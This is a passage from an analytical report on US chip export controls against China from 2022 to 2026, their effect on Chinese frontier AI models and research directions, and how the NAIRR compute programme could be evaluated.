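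Comparing approved with rejected applicants would not reliably measure the award's effect either. Suppose that 80% of approved teams publish a paper within two years and only 50% of rejected teams do. The difference is 30 percentage points, but reviewers choose teams with experience, a feasible plan and good prospects of quick progress. If 70% of the approved teams would have published anyway, the award added only 10 points. The comparison overstates the award's effect more when reviewers are better at identifying strong teams.

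Some of the NAIRR pilot's compute was not new. CSET points out that many of the pilot's machines were already nearly full with other research. When NAIRR gives an AI project time on such a machine, it takes that time from another researcher, perhaps a chemist running a simulation. The XSEDE results suggest that the chemist would then publish less, and a count of NAIRR papers leaves out that loss. This is less of a problem for donated cloud credits and new machines such as Horizon, which add to the total supply.

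An analysis similar to the XSEDE one would be possible if NSF recorded which requests NAIRR's matching committee cut because computing time was short, rather than on the reviewers' advice. Researchers would also need better information on results. Recipients must send updates of two or three paragraphs after one month and six months, and then a final report, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. Many AI papers take longer than that to appear, so NSF would have to keep tracking projects after their computing time ended. It would also have to track the applicants it turned down.

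## Export controls and the development of frontier models in China

Public programmes rarely supply enough compute for frontier pre-training, which the US government hopes to slow in China through export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, has changed them every year since 2022.

### Limits on chips, 2022 to 2024

Under the first rules, of 7 October 2022, a company needed a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits. One was on processing and the other on the speed of the chip's connections to other chips. BIS measures processing by total processing performance (TPP):

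$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak speed in trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The H800 has the same TPP, but its connections run at 400 gigabytes a second. That was below the limit of 600, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

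BIS removed this option in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced the connection test with a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. This limit makes it harder to replace one banned chip with several small ones. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to discourage resale, and to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 fell just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing speed but slightly faster memory, so it is poor for pre-training but good for inference.

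The December 2024 rules covered chips that China makes for itself. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor, because the processor would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. BIS put this memory under export control to delay advanced AI in China and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US technology, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* reports. Such controls take effect slowly because manufacturers can use up their stocks first.

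### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned at the same time that anyone using Ascend chips from Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, "risks violating" US law.

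The US government also reversed its policy on the H20. It told Nvidia in April 2025 that the chip needed an export licence, agreed in July to grant licences, and announced in August that it would take 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing refusal by default with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The seller must show that shipments to China do not exceed half of those to US customers, that a US laboratory has tested the chips, and that the buyer screens its own customers. Refusal remained the default for Chinese companies' facilities outside China, so a Chinese company could install H200s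 in Beijing but probably not in Malaysia.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licences case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Licences refused by default |

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports because it wants companies to depend less on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. China's chip shortage in late 2026 is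 therefore partly the result of Chinese policy.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providers of computing capacity did not need a licence, because they shipped nothing to the user. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

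Under the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this limit at 758 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. The supplier must ask the data centre how it screens its customers, and if the data centre can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the access.

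Operators that already rent out more than this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some US-linked buyers. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

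The threshold leaves room for a good deal of research. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which is 2.7 times the limit. But 757 H800s, one fewer than the number that would exceed it, could supply the same 2.788 million GPU-hours in

$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{757 \times 24} \approx 153\ \text{days}$$

A company could therefore still rent enough computing power from a single provider, without a licence, to train a model of late-2024 size in five months or to run the largest experiment in Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning in under a week. Pre-training a 2026 frontier model takes far more. BIS will decide licences case by case, so the effect of the controls also depends on how many it grants.

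More export controls may follow this rule. BIS now holds that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, but it earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over such services. That support could help a company challenge the rule in court. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists this bill with three others. The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt US limits on chipmaking tools. A House committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026, but none of the four appears to have become law by early December. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were then considering tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking the president's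 approval.

### How much compute China has

Nobody has a full count of either country's chips. Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their database of AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The database covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose their clusters. It also records where machines are, not who uses them, so a cluster in Malaysia that Alibaba rents doesn't count as Chinese.

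The flow of new chips is a little easier to estimate. The table combines the Center for a New American Security's 2025 estimate of smuggling, congressional testimony from BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, and Reuters's figures for sales and stocks.

| Source of chips | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Smuggling in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025 | At most 200,000 |
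| Licensed H200s, three months to 25 October 2026 | About 80,000, if each cost $30,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |

The stock in Hong Kong is larger than the other three rows combined, so if Beijing let it in, it would add more compute than a year of smuggling and a year of Huawei's production together. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024. The median estimate for smuggling amounts to less than a third of that.

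Chip counts overstate China's computing power because Chinese chips are weaker. Feith, a former US official who supports the controls, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei can make up some of the difference by linking more chips together, but this uses more electricity and requires enough chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and that it will become clear in 2027 whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

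### DeepSeek-V3 and the factor of eleven

The best-known evidence that the controls have failed is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, or about $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Meta had reported 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better on most tests. Meta's figure is about 11 times DeepSeek's, and some commentators took that ratio as a measure of how much better DeepSeek's algorithms were.

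Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses on that token:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters used per token} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The two companies published both quantities, so it's possible to see where the ratio comes from.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
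| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Estimated FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| Reported GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first row. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. Llama uses all of its parameters for every token. Meta knew about mixture-of-experts models, which Google researchers had been building for years, but wrote that it chose the simpler design because it was more stable to train. The ratio therefore compares an efficient design with a deliberately cautious one, and it would be different for another American model.

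Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, the ratio falls from 11 to about 5. Amodei also argued that V3's cost was close to what the trend predicted, because V3 roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older and training costs had been falling several-fold each year. Amodei runs a competitor and has lobbied for the controls, but his point about falling costs doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures. The fairest comparison would be with GPT-4o, which has a combined benchmark score of 95.5 to V3's 94.1 in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's training compute.

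The figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours also covers only the final run, and DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and trial runs. If the final run took the same share of research compute as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, between about 10% and 23%, DeepSeek's total would be 12 to 29 million GPU-hours. Applying other companies' shares to DeepSeek is a guess, but a lab with only enough chips for the final run could not have developed the model.

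DeepSeek's engineers showed skill. Both runs achieved about a third of their chips' peak 16-bit speed, even though the H800's slower connections should have been a handicap. One reason is that DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

DeepSeek-V3 is narrower evidence about export controls than is often assumed, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the 2022 rules allowed and the 2023 rules banned. It shows that a good team with a few thousand near-frontier chips could build a near-frontier model, but not what the same team could have done with H20s or Ascends.

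### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told a Chinese technology publication in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another from data. He therefore did not think that Chinese labs had an algorithmic lead that made chips unnecessary. DeepSeek may have closed some of the compute gap itself with V3, which it released five months later.

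When DeepSeek published V3.2 in December 2025, it wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more for pre-training. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference.

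Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, whereas American companies could put far more of theirs into research on the next generation of models. A company could free compute for research by turning customers away, but it would lose revenue that pays for that research.

The most specific forecast comes from Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, which rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. According to an unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The person said that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall, and that the next major model,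 Kimi K4, might be delayed to around the middle of 2027. On the six-month schedule, it would be due in about January.

These accounts should be read with some caution. A company that has fallen behind has a motive to blame export controls rather than its own engineers, and one that hopes to buy American chips has a motive to stress how much it needs them. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, although the rule allows small rentals and licences may be granted. But the complaints are consistent across companies and mostly concern pre-training and customer service.

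### A lag of about three months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a benchmark index with a fixed scale to measure the distance between open-weight models and the best closed ones. For an open-weight model with score *S*, the lag on day *t* is

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \text{first day a public closed model scored at least } S$$

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

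Kimi's lag depends on which date is used. It was 52 days on 23 October, when the model first became available through Moonshot's paid service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

The frequency of releases therefore matters as well as their quality. If a company's models always arrive two months behind the frontier and it releases one every six months, its lag rises from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the lag rises to fourteen months and averages eight. The longer interval that Moonshot forecasts would add three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last.

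Other measures mostly give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and estimates the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the better guide to ability in real use. TheZvi's *On Kimi K3* put Moonshot's previous model four to six months behind the frontier, with its post-training closer and its pre-training further away. One would expect this pattern if Chinese labs were short of compute for large runs.

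Rankings can also change quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index in October, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 among public models. A few weeks later it scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi's score fell because Artificial Analysis had revised the tests, and American labs had also released stronger models.

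The lag between open-weight and closed models is also an imperfect measure of the lag between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon can buy any chip it wants. Access to chips is therefore not enough to put a company at the frontier.

### What the lag leaves out

Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. If American labs keep their best models private for longer than Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider than three months.

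The lag also compares single copies of a model and doesn't measure how many copies a country can run, which matters more as AI agents do more of the research work. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 as taking up about 1.56 terabytes, with a recommended set-up of 64 or more AI chips. Chinese models are popular abroad, and in August 2026 they were seven of the ten most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. But anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so foreign data centres can meet that demand without using any of China's chips.

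Finally, some of the progress comes from rivals' models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less compute than discovering how to produce those answers. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling a Claude model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot says that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. TheZvi judges that distillation clearly contributed but was nowhere near the whole explanation.

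If the accusations are right, Kimi's short lag is weak evidence of what a Chinese lab can do with the chips it may legally use. A company that learns from its rivals' outputs can also stay close behind them without being able to overtake them.

### Whether the controls slow frontier models

Miller (2025), in *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's ability to make chips, the quality of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. People who disagree about the controls are often using different tests. Model quality matters most for judging how the controls affect frontier models.

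Those who think the controls work expect the effects to come late and at large scale. Chinese companies entered the period with stocks of good chips, bought H800s for most of a year, and then rented what they could not buy. The compute behind notable models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, a cluster that matches the frontier today will have about a fifth of the necessary compute after one year and a twenty-eighth after two. A shortage would therefore hardly show at first and then grow quickly, which fits what Liang, Lin and Moonshot have described. On this view, the three-month lag depends on overseas rental and distillation, and the US government and American companies only began seriously closing both routes in 2026. Some who worry about loosening the rules also think Chinese companies are short of compute. Tang and Tran (2026), for example, argue in *A Changing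 Export Control Landscape* that H200 sales help these companies offset a shortage of compute for frontier training in the short term.

One argument against the controls is that after four years, a Chinese company has the best open-weight model in the world and is about three months behind the best public closed models. The rules have repeatedly let through what they were supposed to stop. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy inconsistent and argues that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. The chip shortage may even have helped Chinese developers by rewarding efficient methods. Z.ai, for example, says that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. The controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing a reason to insist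 that they do. Beijing turned away 600,000 H200s, evidently because it thinks independence is worth a temporary shortage.

The strongest argument that the controls could backfire is that they may push China to build its own chip industry, but that effect lies mostly in the future. Huawei's output is still small, and China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022. The evidence that scarcity produced better methods is also weaker than it seems, since a lab with plenty of chips benefits from efficient methods too.

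The two sides mostly agree about the facts and disagree about what would have happened without the controls. Chinese labs are about three months behind American ones, which is consistent with several answers. If Chinese labs with unlimited access to chips would now be level with American ones, the controls have delayed them by about three months. If they would be three months behind anyway, because they started later or have less money, the controls have not delayed them at all. If they would be three months ahead, the controls have delayed them by about six months.

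There is also no good substitute for the missing comparison. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls took effect, so there is almost no record of how Chinese chatbots were progressing before then. Amazon differs from Moonshot in too many ways besides its chip supply to show what Moonshot would have done with more chips. The controls have also been loosened, tightened and evaded so often that no period shows the effect of a single stable policy.

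The remote-access rule offers a slightly better test, because it affects companies unequally. According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down in 2027 and the others don't, the rule is a plausible cause. But there are only a few companies, they chose their own suppliers, and American labs tightened their defences against distillation in the same months. In November, Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, was already late, and a person familiar with it partly blamed those defences.

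Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the crackdown on distillation to affect post-training, and so the smaller updates between major releases, while he expects limits on compute to delay the major releases. This suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. If Moonshot keeps updating Kimi K3 on schedule but K4 arrives in mid-2027 or later, a shortage of compute is the likelier explanation. If the updates slow down first, distillation probably mattered more than supporters or critics of the controls have acknowledged.

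## Export controls and what Chinese researchers study

A shortage of chips may change which problems researchers work on, even if they write as many papers as before and their best models keep up. A country's research changes direction when some topics take up a larger share of it. China's output of AI papers could triple without any change of direction.

Barnett's count of training methods covers years when the leading labs had plenty of chips. Barnett expects that researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and probably invent different kinds of methods, but did not model this. Chinese companies have an obvious reason to want more efficient models. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes major developers and cloud providers slowing their services, limiting access and raising prices. If a company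 uses 10,000 chips to serve its customers, a method that halves the computing needed for each answer would free 5,000 of them. An American company could buy 5,000 more chips instead, but a Chinese company may have no legal way to get them.

Some Chinese labs have worked hard on efficiency. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba has pushed to store each number in its Qwen models in only four bits, and Moonshot designed a version of Kimi K2 to use four-bit numbers from the start. But American labs and chipmakers are developing four-bit formats too. Examples like these can't show whether the controls changed the direction of Chinese research. That would require comparing how much work the US and China each did on efficiency before and after the controls.

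### Efficiency papers in China and the United States

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) attempted this comparison in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They collected AI papers posted from 2022 through 2025 on arXiv, an online archive where researchers usually post papers before peer review. They searched titles and abstracts for words that suggest work on one of six topics.

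| Topic | What researchers try to do | Examples of search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Make a model smaller, for example by storing its numbers less precisely or removing the least useful ones | Quantization, pruning, distillation |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Adapt a model by training a small part of it, or a small add-on, and leaving the rest unchanged | LoRA, adapter, prompt tuning |
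| Inference efficiency | Get answers from a finished model faster or with fewer chips | Low latency, speculative decoding |
| Training compute | Train an equally good model with fewer calculations | Training cost, GPU-hours |
| Memory efficiency | Fit a model, or the data it needs while training, into less memory | Memory footprint, gradient checkpointing |
| On-device use | Run models on phones, sensors and other small machines | Edge device, microcontroller |

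To count, a paper had to connect the topic with a constraint such as compute, memory or cost. For each topic *k* and quarter *q*, Jin and colleagues calculated

$$(CN_{kq} - US_{kq}) - (CN_{k,\,2022Q3} - US_{k,\,2022Q3})$$

where *CN* and *US* are the numbers of contributions by authors at Chinese and American institutions. The third quarter of 2022 was the last before the first chip controls, so a positive result means that China has gained on the United States since then.

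Jin and colleagues report that after the export controls, China's "relative research emphasis" grew in areas including compression, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, inference and on-device use. Most of this work belongs to inference efficiency and post-training, where one would expect a chip shortage to stimulate research.

"Emphasis" suggests a share of each country's research, but the formula compares absolute numbers. In the invented figures below, neither country changes its emphasis.

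| | 2022, third quarter | 2025, fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese contributions, all AI topics | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Chinese contributions on compression | 400 (4%) | 1,200 (4%) |
| American contributions, all AI topics | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| American contributions on compression | 300 (3%) | 600 (3%) |

The formula gives (1,200 − 600) − (400 − 300) = 500, which would look like a large Chinese shift towards compression. It would still give 100 if both countries' output had doubled. This is a realistic worry, because Jin and colleagues themselves show that China's AI publications grew sharply relative to America's and that China now publishes the most. Dividing each count by the country's total would remove the problem:

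$$\left(\frac{CN_{kq}}{CN_q} - \frac{US_{kq}}{US_q}\right) - \left(\frac{CN_{k,\,2022Q3}}{CN_{2022Q3}} - \frac{US_{k,\,2022Q3}}{US_{2022Q3}}\right)$$

In the invented example, this comes to zero. A second check would be to run the original formula on topics unrelated to chip scarcity. If China gained just as much in sentiment analysis as in compression, the controls would probably not be the cause.

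The study also counts every author, so a paper with six authors at Chinese institutions adds six to China's total. China's count would therefore rise if its teams simply got bigger. Counting this way also makes the results look more precise than they are, because the study calculates its confidence intervals as if the six were independent events. If every paper had six authors, the true intervals would be about 2.4 times as wide (the square root of six).

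The way papers are counted can make a big difference in comparisons of China and the United States. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) reports that China "streaked ahead" at a leading AI conference. When an analyst split the credit for each paper among its institutions, mainland China had 28.1% of the credit and the United States had 28.3%.

### What else changed after 2022

The data begin only two quarters before the baseline, so they can't show whether China was already gaining on the United States in these topics. A figure caption gives the baseline as 2020, but the methods section gives 2022, and the data don't go back to 2020. ChatGPT appeared soon after the first controls, and researchers everywhere began writing about how to run and adapt large language models. Subtracting the American count removes the effect of that boom only if it was equal in both countries.

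It probably didn't, because leading American labs keep many of their methods secret. If an American company finds a cheaper way to run its chatbot and doesn't publish it, the gap in published papers widens in China's favour even though both countries are doing the same work.

Some of the search terms have also spread beyond efficiency research. LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model with less computing power, is now a standard tool for academics in any country. "Distillation" can mean training a small model to imitate a large one, but also training on the outputs of a competitor's model, which a lab might do even if it had plenty of chips.

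Jin and colleagues have become more cautious about causes. They titled the first version of their study *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (2026), but in the current version they say only that the changes are "associated" with American policy. They also describe a cause that came before the controls, Chinese industrial policy. A 2015 government strategy promoted open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan for 2021–2025 made open-source software a national priority. Open-weight models give researchers something to compress and fine-tune, so these policies could have encouraged the same research without any chip shortage.

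### Copies of open-source software

In the other part of the study, Jin and colleagues looked at behaviour over weeks instead of years, which leaves less time for other things to change. They used data from GitHub, a website where programmers share software in projects called repositories. Programmers who want to modify a project usually start by copying it, which GitHub calls forking. The researchers counted weekly forks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chipmaking, and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

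Copies of repositories related to large language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the series the study associates with China, or about one extra copy of each repository every seven weeks. In the American series, they rose by 0.012, or about one every 19 months. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted chips. Jin and colleagues made the same comparison for other software, which helps to rule out a general increase in Chinese programming as the explanation.

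However, the researchers did not know where the people making the copies were. They assigned every copy made before 18:00 to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, which is London time in winter. If the study used those times, the Chinese series covers 18 hours a day, including the whole working day in Europe and India. Someone in New York who copied a repository at 11 a.m. or 8 p.m. in winter would be counted as Chinese.

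The gap may still be real. Mixing other nationalities into both series would normally make a real difference between Chinese and American programmers look smaller. A series that covers three times as many hours would also tend to show a larger rise when activity grows everywhere, but probably about three times as large, not twelve. Activity did increase more during those 18 hours, though part of the increase may have come from programmers in places like Berlin or Bangalore.

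Chinese programmers may also have had other reasons to be more active in those weeks. China's national holiday in early October took up almost all of the week before 7 October 2022, which the study uses as its baseline, so Chinese activity would have risen afterwards anyway. The comparison with other software corrects for this if the holiday reduced both kinds of copying equally. After the December 2024 rules, DeepSeek released V3 within the five-week window, which would have drawn attention to language-model software.

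Even a perfect measure of copying would show interest in open software rather than a change in research topics. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers mentioned Chinese open-weight models in their papers at broadly similar rates. If the controls had pushed Chinese researchers towards these models, we might expect a larger difference, although the models are good and free, which is reason enough for researchers in either country to use them.

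### Chips in Chinese universities

Scarcity can explain the choice of topics only if the researchers were short of chips. The evidence that university groups were short is mixed.

Many Chinese institutes had bought good chips before the controls. Cyprus Mail's *Banned US AI chips in high demand at Chinese state institutes* (2022) describes a Reuters review of public purchasing notices from state bodies, which found that even lesser-known institutes supported by municipal and provincial governments had bought A100 chips. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that ten Chinese entities, including universities, obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers from resellers after the United States tightened the rules in late 2023.

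The trade continued with newer chips. A later Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and papers, carried in NDTV's *Explained* (2025), found that dozens of universities and research institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s before Washington allowed their sale. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that the lab owned eight. Researchers at four institutions, including Tsinghua University, used four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

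Fifty-six chips would fill only seven eight-chip servers, though C4ADS counted only purchases that named the chip and considers its figures an underestimate. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey of mostly American academics, well-equipped respondents also had four to eight chips, and few of them had any as fast as an H200. A group that can get eight chips through a reseller has little reason to change its topic because of the controls. But tenders and advertisements reveal only the groups that succeeded in getting chips, so this evidence misses any that gave up looking.

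Published papers also don't suggest that Chinese researchers were unusually short of hardware. Chen and colleagues ranked language-processing papers by the computing capacity they reported. Of the papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for their year, the highest share of any country compared, including the United States.

That result is an imperfect measure of scarcity. It includes papers by companies and joint papers with foreign partners, who may have supplied the machines. It pools data from 2020 to 2025, so it can't show whether China's position worsened after the controls. It also counts only peak speed, so the H800 scores the same as the H100 despite its slower connections between chips.

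If scarcity did redirect research, the shift towards efficiency should be stronger among company researchers than among academics, because company projects need far more chips. Jin and colleagues identified company authors to see which models they mentioned, but did not count their efficiency papers separately.

### How Chinese firms replaced what they could not buy

The clearest evidence on how controls affect Chinese companies' research comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with possible military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this change as a natural experiment, comparing firms that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only goods in the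 dropped ones.

Firms that relied on the controlled goods imported far less of them, and other countries' suppliers did not make up the difference. But these firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3% compared with other firms. Their applications rose both on the controlled technologies (65.1%) and on other subjects (41.6%). The shift toward the controlled technologies was sharper among their Chinese suppliers, whose patent applications related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled while their other applications did not rise significantly.

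Critics of the chip controls expect this pattern, but officials did not choose which goods to control at random. They dropped categories partly because they mattered less to the military or because China could buy them elsewhere. If Beijing also increased its support for militarily important industries after 2007, the firms that had imported controlled goods would have done more research anyway. The 2007 rule also covered a wide range of industrial goods, many of which were probably easier to copy than a leading AI chip.

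Studies disagree about how being placed on the US Entity List affects innovation at Chinese firms. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, compared 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that listing raised patent applications and research spending.

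Zhang and colleagues studied companies listed on China's stock markets from 2017 to 2022. Listed companies can raise money to replace a lost supplier more easily than most firms. Cao and colleagues covered a broader set of firms that file patents, and the whole decline they found came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing a supplier may therefore stimulate research while losing a research partner reduces it. But Cao and colleagues also found a modest increase in patents among firms that develop the technologies the sanctioned fields build on, similar to the result for suppliers in 2007.

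Trade records show the same effort to replace American goods. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, estimate that controls between 2020 and 2023 cut American chip exports to China by 21% and raised other countries' exports of chipmaking machines to China by an average of 66.2%, or about $11 billion a year. Some of this increase was probably stockpiling, since Chinese buyers had reason to expect tighter rules, but it also gave Chinese engineers equipment to develop their own chips.

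Replacing Nvidia in AI has been slower. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips will make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the top Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, still rely mainly on Nvidia. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that some Chinese commentators have argued for rejecting American chips even when Washington allows their sale. Companies that switch may therefore be responding to Chinese policy as much as to American rules.

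### Research on chip design

If the controls redirected Chinese research, work on chips would be an obvious place to look for the change. *The state of global chip research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, counted about 475,000 articles on chip design and manufacturing from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 34% had authors at Chinese institutions, 18% at European ones and 15% at American ones. Chinese authors contributed to half of the most-cited 10% of articles, compared with 22% for American authors. Tom's Hardware wrote in *China doubles US research output on next-gen chips amid export bans* that the trade war "fuels a research wave".

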